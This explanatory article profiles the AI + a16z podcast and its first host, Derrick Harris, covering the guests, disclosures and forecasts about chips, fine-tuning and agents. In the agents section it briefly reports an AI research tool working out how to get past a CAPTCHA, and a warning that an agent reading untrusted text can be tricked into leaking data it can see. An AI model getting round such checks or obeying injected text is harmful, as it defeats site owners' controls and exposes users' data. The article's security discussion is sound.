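# Derrick Harris and the AI + a16z podcast: its guests and its account of AI progress

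## Who Derrick Harris is and how the podcast works

AI + a16z is a podcast about artificial intelligence that the US venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) started in April 2024. Derrick Harris, an editor at the firm and a former technology journalist, was its first host. Most episodes are conversations with people who build AI models or sell products and services around them, and several of them run companies in which a16z owns shares.

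a16z is a venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz started in 2009. It raises money from outside investors, buys stakes in young private companies, known as portfolio companies, and earns its return if a few of them become very valuable. Its senior members, mostly investors, are called partners, and general partners lead the investments. Harris has also held the title "editorial partner", but his job was to edit and interview, not to choose investments.

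### From Gigaom to a16z

Harris has a bachelor's degree in print journalism and a law degree from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. His a16z staff biography highlights his time at Gigaom, a technology news site where he covered cloud computing (renting computing power and storage over the internet), big data and AI. By September 2015 he was writing about the same subjects for Fortune. His articles from late that month include one on how Tinder used data to improve its matches and another on machine learning software that the company Pivotal had open-sourced.

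He then set up on his own with ARCHITECHT, a newsletter with an accompanying podcast. Product Hunt's *Derrick Harris* describes it as a twice-weekly mix of links, analysis and interviews on AI, cloud computing and data science. ARCHITECHT (2017) lists among its April 2017 guests Anthony Goldbloom, who had just sold the machine learning competition site Kaggle to Google, and Gleb Budman of the storage company Backblaze, who explained the economics behind a 60 percent cut in its download prices. AI + a16z has a similar format, in which the head of a technical company explains a market to an interviewer who has followed it for years. The ARCHITECHT podcast ran for at least 84 episodes, paused, and returned for a short run whose last listed episode dates from December 2020. One guest from that run, Barry McCardel of the data company Hex, appeared years later on AI + a16z, where the a16z general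 partner Sarah Wang interviewed him.

Harris's work on the newsletter and podcast overlapped with content marketing jobs at several business software companies, where he produced articles, newsletters and podcasts to attract customers. Product Hunt lists him at one of them, Replicated, whose chief executive, Grant Miller, was the guest when the ARCHITECHT podcast returned from its break. Harris also managed editorial content for Tanzu, VMware's cloud software business unit, until he left for a16z. The Tanzu blog has posts by him from July 2019 on, including one that advised companies to start small with AI and choose their projects carefully.

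At a16z, Harris first worked for Future, a technology publication that the firm owned. Future's page on him lists his beat as enterprise software and AI, and his interviews there include one with Jeremy Howard about specialists from other fields who take up deep learning. He also helped compile the "AI Canon", the firm's reading list on modern AI. His latest known role is editor, managing the flow of content for two of the firm's investing teams: Infra, which backs the technical products that other software depends on, and American Dynamism, which backs defence and industrial companies. The biography that gives this role was online in November 2025, but the newest item on it is a podcast episode from July 2024, so the description may predate November 2025. A podcast directory still listed Harris as the show's publisher in May 2026, but such credits can outlast the job. Neither record shows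 whether he is still at a16z in late 2026.

### Why a venture capital firm makes podcasts

In April 2025 a16z bought Turpentine, a network of technology podcasts, and made its creator, Erik Torenberg, a general partner. The announcement, *Introducing Erik Torenberg* (Andreessen and Torenberg, 2025), repeats an old description of the firm as "a media company that monetizes via investing". An ordinary media company earns its money from advertising or subscriptions, but a16z can offer its shows for free and earn its return through its investments. Founders who know the firm are more likely to want its money, and companies it already partly owns get an audience.

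Martin Casado, the general partner who runs the firm's infrastructure investing, gave a fuller account in a16z's *Jack Altman & Martin Casado on the Future of VC* (2025), a conversation with Altman, an investor who hosts the podcast Uncapped. Casado's main argument, in the transcript from StationLM (2026), is that the press has turned against technology companies. When he was a founder, he recalled, a venture firm knew a few reporters and could easily get a new company a lukewarm or friendly article. He now considers talking to reporters dangerous because a founder cannot know what they will write, and he concludes that a firm that wants to help its companies has to own a channel. He also said that marketing to businesses used to build up slowly, whereas attention now comes in bursts. The two were talking on the day OpenAI launched GPT-5, and Casado remarked that any company with its own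 news that day would have gone unnoticed unless it had anticipated the launch.

Casado offered no evidence about the press beyond his own experience, and he is an interested party. But he also acknowledged that media may matter little to investing. He said most of the best investors he had known in 20 years had no media presence and did not want one, and he did not know whether publicity and good returns were correlated. He also said that most companies with great brands built them without a venture firm's help, and that he had never seen a company win or lose by marketing. He therefore made only a modest claim for a firm's own channels, that they give a portfolio company reach when it is ready to launch something.

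a16z is less modest in its 2026 account of its media team, which describes a "reverse pitch", the point in a meeting when the investors start selling themselves to the founder, and lists media among the critical things they offer. The firm reports a million followers on X, a quarter of a million newsletter subscribers and a million podcast downloads a month, and says that, unlike agencies and other investors, "we can guarantee you distribution". It quotes several satisfied founders, including Mohammad Norouzi, chief executive of the image-generation company Ideogram, who had been a guest on AI + a16z in June 2024.

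The same account uses a writer's phrase, "insider media", for work that people in an industry make for one another, which the writer calls the opposite of journalism. Harris came from journalism. He knows the field well enough to ask founders good questions, which improves the 2024 episodes. But the programme belongs to an investor, some guests come from that investor's own companies, and nobody involved has much reason to press a guest on a product's weak points.

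### Format and output

The podcast released a two-minute trailer on 8 April 2024 and its first two episodes on 12 April. In one, Harris and the a16z partner Matt Bornstein talked with Naveen Rao of the data company Databricks about how businesses were using AI. The other was a panel from that February on open source AI, with speakers from the Linux Foundation, Mozilla and Stanford. In its launch post, a16z (2024) said that the podcast "captures our thinking on AI" and promised episodes on models, cybersecurity and the tools for building and running generative AI. The show's standing description says it features engineers, founders, experts and the firm's general partners.

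Four terms come up in nearly every episode:

- A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on text to predict and produce language. ChatGPT runs on one.
- Inference means running a trained model to get answers, as opposed to training it. Training is mostly an upfront cost, while the cost of inference recurs with every question a user asks.
- An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. The boundary is vague, and the notes to one episode in a16z's feed speak of a "continuum from copilots to agents", a copilot being an assistant that makes suggestions while a person does the work.
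- An open model is one whose trained weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, anyone can download and run. Guests often say "open source" for this, somewhat loosely, since a developer can publish the weights and keep the training data private.

Play Podcasts' *AI + a16z* listed 96 episodes in mid-May 2026, totaling about 70 hours, with a median length of 41 minutes. Most episodes run between 37 and 48 minutes, but in spring 2026 one ran 18 minutes and another ran an hour and 39 minutes.

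Play Podcasts describes the show as weekly, which is roughly right, but episodes have become more frequent. The feed had 34 episodes in February 2025, ten months after the launch, or between three and four a month. It added 22 in the first four and a half months of 2026, or about five a month. Later counts differ because directories treat trailers and reruns differently. StationLM's *AI + a16z* listed 104 episodes in June 2026, and My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast AI + a16z* listed 101 in early July, including the trailer. These are the latest dated figures, so the total for late 2026 is uncertain.

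AI + a16z is one of about a dozen programmes on the a16z podcast network, and it overlaps with the others. By the autumn of 2026, the firm's main programme, the a16z Show, was releasing an episode almost every day, many of them about AI infrastructure. Some conversations run on both programmes, including the June 2026 interview with Will Bryk, whose company Exa builds search engines for AI agents.

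Founder interviews make up the largest part of the catalogue. In other episodes, a16z partners talk among themselves or with Harris, as Bornstein and Guido Appenzeller did in May 2024 about the state of the market. In its first months the show also reran older discussions. On 1 May 2024 it reran one from July 2020 about GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and in July 2024 it reran an even older one about the Go-playing system AlphaGo.

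The podcast also runs feed drops, which are episodes first made for another podcast. They became common in 2026, after the firm's partners had taken over most of the interviewing from Harris. Of the 17 episodes between 27 January and 12 May 2026, at least seven were feed drops. Their sources included a *Wall Street Journal* podcast and one from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. In five of the seven, the guests were a16z's own partners.

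Feed drops also make it harder for listeners to tell when a conversation took place. Casado's conversation with Altman dates from the day GPT-5 launched in August 2025, but it didn't appear on AI + a16z until 3 March 2026, and the show notes did not mention the delay. AI changes from month to month, so a remark about what models can do may be out of date by the time it reaches this feed.

### The investment notice

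The notes to the 2026 episodes end with a standard disclaimer. In the version used that spring, a16z states that the content is for information only, is not investment advice, and is not aimed at investors in its funds. The firm also warns that it and its affiliates "may maintain investments in the companies discussed", and refers listeners to a disclosures page. The 2024 notes, as My Podcast Data reproduces them, have no such disclaimer.

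The notice discloses only that a conflict of interest is possible. It does not specify which companies a16z has a stake in, how large the stakes are, or which partners made the investments. The wording is the same whether the guest runs a portfolio company or two a16z employees are discussing a research problem, so it does not show whether a particular episode involves a conflict. To find out, a listener has to look the company up in the list of investments on a16z's website. According to the legal text under the launch post, that list omits investments that the companies have not allowed a16z to disclose.

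Some older notes were more informative. When Edo Liberty, the founder of the database company Pinecone, appeared in April 2024, the notes linked to a post titled "Investing in Pinecone", and the episodes with Ideogram and the security company Socket had similar links. In May 2026 Pinecone's new chief executive, Ash Ashutosh, discussed the launch of a product called Nexus with the a16z partner Peter Levine. The notes for that episode had the general warning but no such link.

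The legal text under the launch post also states that some of the information comes from portfolio companies and that a16z has not independently verified it, so a founder's figures for revenue or performance are the founder's own claims. It adds that opinions are those of the individuals who express them, not of the firm's investment management company. This fits awkwardly with the promise, higher on the same page, that the podcast captures "our thinking". The disclaimer is a reason to credit each prediction to the person who made it. But when several general partners argue for the same policy on a channel their firm owns, it is fair to take that as a sign of where the firm stands.

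## Harris's interviews in 2024: models, inference and business adoption

Harris spoke on at least 15 episodes of AI + a16z in 2024. The dates, guests and partners in the table come from listings on the podcast app Metacast and on My Podcast Data. The last column is "yes" where the episode notes link to an a16z investment announcement or the firm's stake is otherwise on record. "Unconfirmed" does not mean a16z had no stake.

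| Date (2024) | Guest | Company | a16z partner present | a16z portfolio company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 April | Naveen Rao | Databricks | Matt Bornstein | Yes |
| 19 April | Anjney Midha | a16z | Guest is a partner | – |
| 26 April | Edo Liberty | Pinecone | Satish Talluri | Yes |
| 3 May | Feross Aboukhadijeh | Socket | Joel de la Garza | Yes |
| 10 May | Zane Lackey, Joel de la Garza | a16z | Guests are partners | – |
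| 15 May | Dean de Beer, Kevin Tian, Travis McPeak | Command Zero, Doppel, Resourcely | None named | Unconfirmed |
| 17 May | Guido Appenzeller, Matt Bornstein | a16z | Guests are partners | – |
| 7 June | Mohammad Norouzi | Ideogram | Jennifer Li | Yes |
| 14 June | Tony Holdstock-Brown | Inngest | Yoko Li | Unconfirmed |
| 21 June | Alasdair Monk | Poolside | Yoko Li | Unconfirmed |
| 19 July | Robert Nishihara | Anyscale | Jennifer Li | Unconfirmed |
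| 26 July | Dean de Beer | Command Zero | Joel de la Garza | Unconfirmed |
| 13 September | Nikhil Buduma | Ambience | None | Yes, by 2025 at the latest |
| 23 October | Anjney Midha | a16z | Guest is a partner | – |
| 25 October | Anjney Midha | a16z | Guest is a partner | – |

Contributor credits don't reliably show who spoke in an episode. a16z's *Data Management for Enterprise LLMs* (2025) lists Harris as a contributor to two more episodes from late 2024, with Ben Firshman of Replicate and Jesse Zhang of Decagon, but the notes on Metacast name only a partner as the interviewer in each. The table omits both episodes, as well as Harris's June conversation with Midha about SB 1047, a California AI bill, which ran on the firm's main podcast.

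In five of the 15 episodes, the only guests were a16z partners. The other ten brought in 11 people from 11 companies, and nine of the 11 had founded the company they spoke for. A partner joined eight of those ten episodes. None of the guests worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and none came from a university, a regulator or a company that only bought AI. The account of AI progress in these episodes therefore comes from people who sell AI products and people who invest in them. They know what customers ask for and complain about, but they had much less reason to question whether customers needed the products.

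They were still frank about the technology's faults. Liberty's company, Pinecone, sells a database for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. He called RAG "clunky and weird and hard to get right". Aboukhadijeh, whose company Socket uses LLMs to search open source code for malicious packages, said that a model was not as good as a human reader, but that nobody could pay humans to read all that code. Monk, who was designing Poolside's AI coding tool, complained in *Developer Tool UX in the Age of Generative AI* (Monk, Li and Harris, 2024) that typing into a prompt bar threw away 30 years of knowledge about how people use computers. But most of these were faults that the speaker's own company was working to fix, so admitting them did it little harm and even helped to explain why it existed.

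### Chips for a settled design

Rao had founded and sold two AI companies. Intel bought Nervana Systems, a chip start-up, and Databricks bought MosaicML, which helped customers train their own models. In *Scoping the Enterprise LLM Market* (Rao, Bornstein and Harris, 2024), he used Nervana's history to explain why Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) had been so hard to beat.

A chip that supports fewer operations has more space and power for each one, so a specialised chip can be faster than a general one as long as customers keep running the kind of model it was made for. Nervana concentrated on two types of neural network, multilayer perceptrons and convolutional nets. Researchers then moved to residual networks, which are also convolutional but pass information between layers differently. They also looked at doing convolutions in the frequency domain instead of the time domain, which changes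 the pattern of the arithmetic again. GPUs were flexible enough to handle these changes.

By 2024 most developers had settled on the transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all LLMs. Rao argued that chipmakers could now build something "a little bit less flexible, but more performant", and that Nvidia would finally face some competition that year. He also thought the industry had relied too heavily on this one design. That complicates his argument, because a chip built specifically for the transformer loses value if researchers move to another design. However, he expected the successor to be a modification of the transformer, in which case the chip might remain useful.

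In October 2024, Midha described the GPU market to Harris in *How GPU Access Helps Startups Be Agile* (Midha and Harris, 2024), and every chip he named was Nvidia's. He said start-ups had been competing for Nvidia's H100s, and those that had signed long contracts for them were now nervous about its next line, Blackwell, which early tests suggested was two and a half times as powerful.

Rao's engineering argument has lasted better. In *Building the Real-World Infrastructure for AI, with Google, Cisco & a16z* (Patel, Vahdat and Raghuram, 2025), executives from Google, which designs its own AI chips, and the networking company Cisco discussed why the next generation of infrastructure would need co-design, meaning that engineers design its parts to fit one another. That is close to what Rao had in mind. But computing power was still scarce in October 2025, and a later a16z episode still had the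 title *Can Anyone Catch NVIDIA?*

### Customised or off-the-shelf models

Rao also said that supervised learning, the older method, was too hard and expensive to catch on widely among businesses. A company had to collect a large set of examples, each labeled with the correct answer, and then employ engineers to train a model on them. With an LLM, Rao said, a company can start from a base model that can already handle language and general concepts, and then add what it knows about its own field. Even a little data yields something useful, and more data gradually improves the result.

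The usual way to do this in 2024 was fine-tuning, or continuing a model's training on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Rao expected a typical business unit to have an infrastructure team of five people, compared with a hundred at a large AI lab, and said such teams would need tools that hide the details. His company, Databricks, sold such tools, so he had a commercial interest in this view.

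a16z's surveys of large companies suggest that he was right about the small amount of data and wrong about what companies would do with it. For *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the firm surveyed 100 chief information officers in 15 industries and interviewed more than two dozen buyers. Fine-tuning had become less important to them because newer models were more capable and could take in much longer prompts. One company reported that, instead of fine-tuning on its data, "you just dump it into a long context" and get nearly the same result. Prompts are also cheaper, and a company can move them from one developer's model to another's with less work. A fine-tuned model ties the company to a version that may soon be out of date. Some companies with very specific needs still fine-tuned, among them a streaming service that adapted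 open models for video search.

The next survey, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), found that large companies had moved further towards writing better prompts and sending different tasks to different models. More than a third now preferred closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Start-ups often used fine-tuned open models.

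Neither survey is neutral evidence. a16z owns part of OpenAI, the market leader in both surveys, and disclosed this in the 2026 report. An outside vendor chose the 2026 respondents non-randomly from companies already using AI. Even so, a finding that customers are losing interest in fine-tuning does not help a16z's investment in Databricks, which makes it somewhat more believable. Databricks has not given up on fine-tuning. In a later interview with Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, its cofounders Matei Zaharia and Reynold Xin discussed specialised models and fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. In the 2025 survey, a16z had singled out that method as one that might bring fine-tuning back.

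### Inference on personal devices

In *Remaking the UI for AI* (Midha and Harris, 2024), Midha traced two lines of development in computing: reasoning, from the first neural networks in 1958 to today's large transformers, and the interface, from the command line to the mouse and then the touchscreen. He expected the next interface to be an AI companion that combines text, voice and vision, and thought this was the better guide to where hardware would go. He was interested in Apple's Vision Pro headset mainly for its effect on suppliers, because once Apple buys depth sensors and displays in bulk, start-ups can afford to experiment with them too.

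In the passage a16z chose for the episode notes, Midha took the popularity of Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own computer, as a sign that consumers want to use language models in private. If a user's data must never leave the device, the model has to run there too, and he expected this to bring "a renaissance of new kinds of chips" for inference. Running large models on a phone is hard because a model uses its weights again for every fragment of text it produces, and the largest models have far more weights than a phone can hold. Midha thought open models would help because so many developers work on making them efficient.

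The first step of the argument is weak because the people flocking to Ollama were, in Midha's words, developers. They may like it because it costs nothing per question and is easy to tinker with, and neither reason is much evidence of what ordinary consumers want.

Two years later, people at a16z still spoke of this shift as something to come. In *Steven Sinofsky on AI PCs, NVIDIA, and the Future of Computing* (Jaffee and Sinofsky, 2026), Sinofsky explained in June 2026 why inference on the device could become increasingly important. *AI Hardware*, an undated a16z essay, reverses Midha's point about privacy. It predicts that the winning device will probably come from a company "less encumbered by privacy constraints", because the assistant becomes more useful the more it hears. Large companies have become more willing to hand over their data. In the January 2026 survey, about 80 percent were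 comfortable having AI developers host their models directly, up from about 40 percent in March 2024, and some even gave data security as a reason for preferring closed models. Midha was talking about consumers, who may feel differently, but privacy has not yet moved most inference onto personal devices.

He also doubted, more cautiously, whether transformers would lead to multi-step reasoning "of a kind that is essentially unconstrained". Useful multi-step reasoning came quickly. By May 2025, 23 percent of the large companies a16z surveyed were using OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in their products or operations. In the 2026 survey, 54 percent of respondents said reasoning models had sped up their adoption of LLMs.

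### Video and the strain on training systems

Nishihara is chief executive of Anyscale, whose software spreads AI work across many machines. In *Scaling AI for the Coming Data Deluge* (Nishihara, Li and Harris, 2024), he told Jennifer Li and Harris that a focus on video would change generative models and the systems that train them.

The argument rests largely on the size of the data. An hour of speech is roughly 9,000 words, or about 50 kilobytes of text. An hour of uncompressed high-definition video, at 30 frames a second, is about 670 gigabytes, more than ten million times as much. Developers store video in compressed form, so ordinary processors have to decode, cut and filter the clips fast enough to keep the expensive GPUs busy. A system built for text, where loading data is easy, can stall at that point. Two weeks earlier, the podcast episode *Beyond Language* (Midha and Song, 2024)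 had reported that Luma, another a16z company, trained its video model on material equivalent to hundreds of trillions of tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure text.

Nishihara also described more ordinary problems, unrelated to video, that Anyscale offers to handle. Two years earlier, AI had not been a priority for the companies he tried to sell to. Now they were coming to him, and they did not want to spend a year hiring a team of 20 first. Machine learning teams complained that they spent their time managing clusters of computers, or that a finished model took six to 12 weeks to reach customers. Moving a program from a laptop to the cloud, and then from one machine to many, often meant rewriting it.

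The strain had appeared by October 2025, when the executives from Google and Cisco were describing power, computing and networks as the new scarce resources. StationLM quotes Casado, in another a16z conversation, as saying that "there are no dark GPUs" in the AI boom, whereas investors in the internet boom paid for fibre that nobody used.

Video does not seem to be the main cause, though. Midha attributed the earlier GPU shortage to ChatGPT, which he said had made every capacity forecast wrong by a factor of five to ten, because data centres had planned for more training and not for millions of people asking questions. Among the large companies in the 2026 survey, coding was a major source of growth in spending on Anthropic's models, since coding tools process a great deal of text. These surveys cover buyers of language models, so they would miss a lab that was struggling to train on video,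 and Nishihara may well have been right about such labs. But across the industry as a whole, text and the number of users put more visible pressure on computing capacity.

### Industry knowledge against AI skill

Ambience makes software that handles documentation and other clinical work for health systems. Buduma, then its chief scientist, spoke to Harris without a partner present. He argues in *Balancing AI Expertise and Industry Acumen in Vertical Applications* (Buduma and Harris, 2024) that a start-up serving one industry needs to know that industry at least as well as it knows AI.

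If the most valuable companies will be those that build both the application and some of the model beneath it, Buduma said, their founders have to know which tasks in the industry are worth the most and which become more valuable when the same product handles them together. They also need the technical skill to build what he called learning loops. In a hospital, for example, a doctor corrects a draft note, the company measures where its model went wrong, and the next version makes fewer such mistakes. But Buduma called the model "just one part of solving the problem". The product also has to draw on the right company data and fit into the way people already work, and the seller has to work hard to help customers change their habits.

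Buduma's view has held up better than the predictions of Rao, Midha and Nishihara, although his claim of "at least as important" is hard to test. The 2025 survey found companies switching from building their own AI applications to buying them, partly because in-house tools were hard to maintain. More than 90 percent were testing outside products for customer support. Health care, Buduma's own field, was an exception because buyers there worried more about privacy and compliance. In the 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues suggested that returns on AI were modest partly because companies were still learning how to deploy it and often needed a partner to fit the models into real work.

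The same survey found that 65 percent of companies preferred an established supplier's AI product when one was available. They cited trust, simpler purchasing and a better fit with their existing systems. Buduma told start-up founders to build these advantages, but established suppliers already have them.

HLTH (2025), a health care events company, put Ambience's funding at more than $343 million, with a16z and OpenAI among the investors. By then Buduma was chief executive. The a16z general partner Julie Yoo interviewed him in a16z's *Deploying AI in Healthcare* (2026), where they discussed why the founders had run a medical practice, a direct way to learn the industry, before they built a software platform. The summary of the interview on a16z's main show puts adoption of the product above 75 percent at major academic medical centres. That figure comes from a company talking to its own investor,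 and the funding is evidence of what investors believe, not of whether patients or doctors are better off.

### How Harris interviews

The October 2024 conversation about GPUs gives the fullest view of Harris's method, because a16z published a long written version. The questions in it are unlabeled, but the podcast feed credits only Midha and Harris as speakers, so they are presumably Harris's. The firm shortened and edited the text, so the wording of the questions may be an editor's and some follow-ups may be missing.

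The subject was Oxygen, a programme through which a16z finds GPUs for its portfolio companies. The written version has eight short questions that leave room for long answers. They move from what the programme is and what prompted it to what caused the GPU shortage and what will happen next, the order a reporter might use for an explanatory article. The best question is about how the costs of training and inference differ, and a newcomer learns more about the economics of AI from Midha's answer than from most of the predictions in these episodes. He said that training a model for three months might have cost about $20 million at the height of the shortage, but that this sum was predictable. Generating an image might cost a tenth of a cent, but a company that has not launched its product cannot know how many images people will want, and it wastes money on any capacity that sits idle.

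Another question is just a favourable summary of Oxygen, as a programme that lets start-ups concentrate on their product instead of capital spending, and Midha begins his reply with "Right." The closest thing to a challenge is a question at the end about whether such a programme will always be necessary. Midha concedes that cloud companies have become better at forecasting demand, but says small customers will always need help to get the same treatment as big ones.

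Several of Midha's claims went unchallenged. He said that founders get prices "they can't get anywhere else", but the text gives no figures and does not name the cloud companies involved. He explained that those companies take part because a start-up's training supplier has a good chance of becoming its inference supplier too, but he was not asked whether this limits the start-up's later choices. He also described the aim as giving start-ups an unfair advantage over big technology companies. He was not asked what happens to start-ups that a16z has not funded, which have to compete for the same scarce chips. A date error also went uncorrected. Midha said OpenAI's rush for computing power began in January 2022, although he described it as following the launch of ChatGPT, which was in late 2022.

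Two days later, in *Neural Nets and Nobel Prizes* (Midha and Harris, 2024), Midha was asked whether more good research would come from outside the big universities and commercial labs. He first gave the argument against, which is that the most important work still takes more resources than small teams have. He then argued that open models let independent researchers build on the millions of dollars that Meta had spent training Llama.

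## Partners take over the interviews and agents become the main subject, 2025 to 2026

The last episode notes that name Harris as an interviewer are from September 2024, though he presumably also asked the questions in the two October conversations with Midha. After that the partners did the interviewing, as Midha and Jennifer Li had already done that summer when they spoke to several founders without him. The notes reproduced by My Podcast Data for 7 February and 23 May 2025 still link to Harris's X account, but in both episodes a partner spoke with a founder. None of the notes gives a reason for the change.

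Harris may have continued editing. The transcript of *What Is an AI Agent?* (Appenzeller, Bornstein and colleagues, 2025) includes him in its byline, although only three partners speak. He may also have written the short unsigned passages that introduce each new topic.

Between late March and early December 2025, according to the notes on Metacast, Casado and Joel de la Garza led at least five episodes each. De la Garza led most of the episodes with security companies. Midha, Jennifer Li, Yoko Li, Bornstein and Appenzeller led most of the others, and Sarah Wang became a regular interviewer around the end of the year. A partner had also sat in on most of Harris's interviews, so the difference was that the show no longer had a generalist. An investor who covers a market knows what to ask a founder in it, but has less reason to ask for the explanation a newcomer needs. But the partners brought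 in guests from OpenAI and Anthropic, whom Harris's 2024 episodes lacked, and they sometimes disagreed with one another on air.

The podcast and the firm's main programme also reran each other's episodes. a16z's *What Is an AI Agent?* (2025) is the main programme's May rerun of the April conversation. When the main programme reran another episode in December, a16z called the source "the a16z Infra podcast", after the investing team that now supplied most of the interviewers.

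Casado was the guest, alone or with Wang, in four of the early 2026 feed drops that Play Podcasts lists. In the one from the *Wall Street Journal*, two reporters asked him whether the AI spending boom was a bubble. He replied that WorldCom had $40 billion of debt in the dot-com years, while today's technology giants have hundreds of billions on their balance sheets. That is a reason to think the big spenders could survive a loss, but it isn't evidence about whether they will make one.

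### What the partners meant by an agent

In the April 2025 conversation, Appenzeller began with what companies were selling as agents. The simplest was a clever prompt on top of a knowledge base, with a chat window, and Yoko Li pointed out that even the knowledge base was optional. Some people reserved the word for something close to AGI, which would persist for long periods, learn, and work on problems by itself. Li said this kind did not work yet.

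Appenzeller preferred a definition he had heard from Anthropic, that an agent is an LLM running in a loop with tools. The program gives the model a task, and the model calls a tool, such as a web search. The program runs the search and puts the result into the next prompt. The model then selects another step or ends the task. A fixed series of prompts does not qualify, because the programmer has chosen the steps in advance.

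Bornstein objected that ChatGPT with web search already did this, which would make nearly every chatbot an agent. Whether it behaved like one depended on the request. A question about today's weather takes one lookup, but a request for a new philosophy of weather could take the same system many steps. He thought "agent" was mostly a word for AI applications. He also cited a talk in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared agents to self-driving cars, a problem that takes a decade to solve, and said the market was selling "the weekend demo version".

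The objection is stronger against using the word as a label for products than against using the loop to describe behaviour. Bornstein conceded that talking about loops and tools was more productive. Describing a system as a loop also makes it natural to measure how long it can keep going before a person has to step in.

The three were closer together on whether agents replace people. Li said voice agents had taken over part of the work of receptionists, and that some companies were hiring more slowly instead of dismissing anyone. Appenzeller expected agents to replace people outright in a few cases, but more often he expected one person with AI to do the work of two. Bornstein doubted that full replacement was possible even in theory, because somebody still has to give the system a prompt and start it. But if that person only has to start the work once a day, a company may still need far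 fewer people.

### Digital workers at 11x

Less than six weeks earlier, the show had featured 11x, which sold the kind of replacement the partners doubted. Its AI sales representatives find potential customers and contact them. On 20 March 2025 the a16z partner Joe Schmidt interviewed the company's chief technology officer, Prabhav Jain, in an episode called *The Future of Digital Workers*. a16z had announced in *Investing in 11x* that it was leading a funding round for the company. It wrote that 11x's products "actually work" and that one of them, Alice, had three times the response rate of human representatives. The podcast notes link to 11x but not to this announcement.

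TechCrunch published *a16z- and Benchmark-backed 11x has been claiming customers it doesn’t have* the same month. Nearly two dozen people, including investors and current and former employees, told TechCrunch that 11x was in financial difficulty, largely of its own making. Some thought a16z might be considering legal action, which a spokesperson for the firm emphatically denied.

Salesmotion's *When AI SDR Claims Don't Hold Up* (an SDR is a sales development representative) summarises the allegations against 11x and the company's replies. 11x had displayed the logos of ZoomInfo and Airtable, which were not customers, and said the logos had stayed on its website through human error. It had also allegedly counted a full year's revenue from customers who left at a three-month break. A customer who signed for $120,000 a year and left at the break would have paid $30,000, but the reported annual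 figure would still include $120,000. 11x replied that it used contracted revenue and that its investors knew this. Former employees estimated that 70 to 80 percent of customers left.

Salesmotion also sells software to sales teams, so it has an interest in making buyers wary, and the figure for lost customers comes from former staff. Even so, 11x did not deny showing the wrong logos. Parsers VC, a site that tracks start-ups, lists a May 2025 report that the founder, Hasan Sukkar, was stepping down as chief executive because "different growth phases demand different leadership strengths". The show's listings up to June 2026 include no second episode with 11x.

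The case provides little evidence about whether AI can sell. It shows how little a listener can learn about a portfolio company's customers from an interview with the company, even when the interviewer's firm led the investment and had every opportunity to investigate.

### Why coding agents came first

Coding agents did better that year. In August 2025 Midha interviewed Alexander Embiricos, a product lead for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to the notes on Metacast, Codex produced hundreds of thousands of pull requests, or proposed changes to a program's code, in its first month. A corrected typo counts as much as a new feature in that total, but a developer can at least accept or reject each pull request. By November Beyang Liu, chief technology officer of the coding-tools company Sourcegraph, was reporting that agents produced 90 percent of his code.

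Aaron Levie runs Box, which stores documents for businesses. In April 2026, according to a16z, he discussed with Casado and others why coding agents succeed where agents for other office work struggle. Earlier episodes had already explained much of this. Code is text, which LLMs handle best, and a computer can check it. Sujay Jayakar of Convex, which makes tools for building web applications, had tested agents on complete applications. He told Casado in March 2025 that guardrails such as type safety could significantly reduce failures. For example, a type checker rejects a program that tries to add a number to a name, so the agent learns of the mistake at once and can try again, but there is no comparable checker for a sales plan.

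A software team also tends to keep its code, tests and history in one place, whereas the facts behind an office task may be scattered across email, spreadsheets and several databases. Levie's company benefits if businesses organise their documents for agents, but partners with no stake in document storage described the same difficulty.

An agent that works for hours on a task also should not have to start again if a server fails. In February 2026, Samar Abbas, whose company Temporal provides infrastructure for Codex, explained to Wang and Raghu Raghuram how "durable execution" prevents this. The software records each completed step, so another machine can resume from the last one.

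### Permission to act

In October 2025 de la Garza interviewed Ian Livingstone, the chief executive of Keycard, in an episode titled *Keycard: 2026 is the Year of Agents*. According to the episode notes, every company would rush to put agents into production in 2026 and would need companies like Keycard to control them, a forecast that also promoted Keycard's business. The show's 2026 guests reflected that rush, but many of them sold something for agents, and their appearances don't show how many agents were doing useful work.

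Keycard has a market because agents need access to other people's systems. Providing that access is partly a technical problem, and that part was getting easier. In May 2025, David Soria Parra of Anthropic told Yoko Li about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI applications to outside tools. Li said she could now build one MCP server for sending email and use it from several applications, whereas before she had to build a tool for each.

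A standard connection does not determine who may use it. In March 2026 Yoko Li, Appenzeller and de la Garza discussed OpenClaw, an open source personal assistant whose Gmail integration took seven hours to set up. They also discussed agents that ask for domain-wide access, which opens every mailbox in a company and is meant for software that an administrator has vetted. With that access, an assistant that needs one person's calendar could read the chief executive's email. The previous December, Ian Webster of the security company Promptfoo had warned on the show that an agent can be tricked into leaking sensitive data if it can see that data, reads untrusted text and has a way to send data out.

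Appenzeller had argued in April 2025 that consumer companies would resist agents visiting their websites because these companies earn money from human attention. He had watched an AI research tool work out how to get past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep software out. Bornstein did not think a new protocol would persuade companies to give away their core assets, but expected someone to take whatever was publicly visible. Li thought the barriers might matter less if agents could use a browser as a person does.

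Eleven months later, the OpenClaw discussion was still about why DoorDash and Amazon have no incentive to make their services agent-friendly. By then the subject was spreading from shops to business software, and a later episode with George Fraser of the data company Fivetran covered the backlash against agents that access companies' systems. Appenzeller's reasoning about incentives has therefore held up. The security, authentication and access control he wanted within two years were also still missing in spring 2026.

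### Agents on real work

Li's own two-year bet, in April 2025, was on models that could see and operate a screen. She said that an agent browsing the web at the time sent a screenshot to the model every few seconds and often needed several attempts. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7 percent at roughly 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are from the developer's own simulations, but they clearly show the progress Li predicted.

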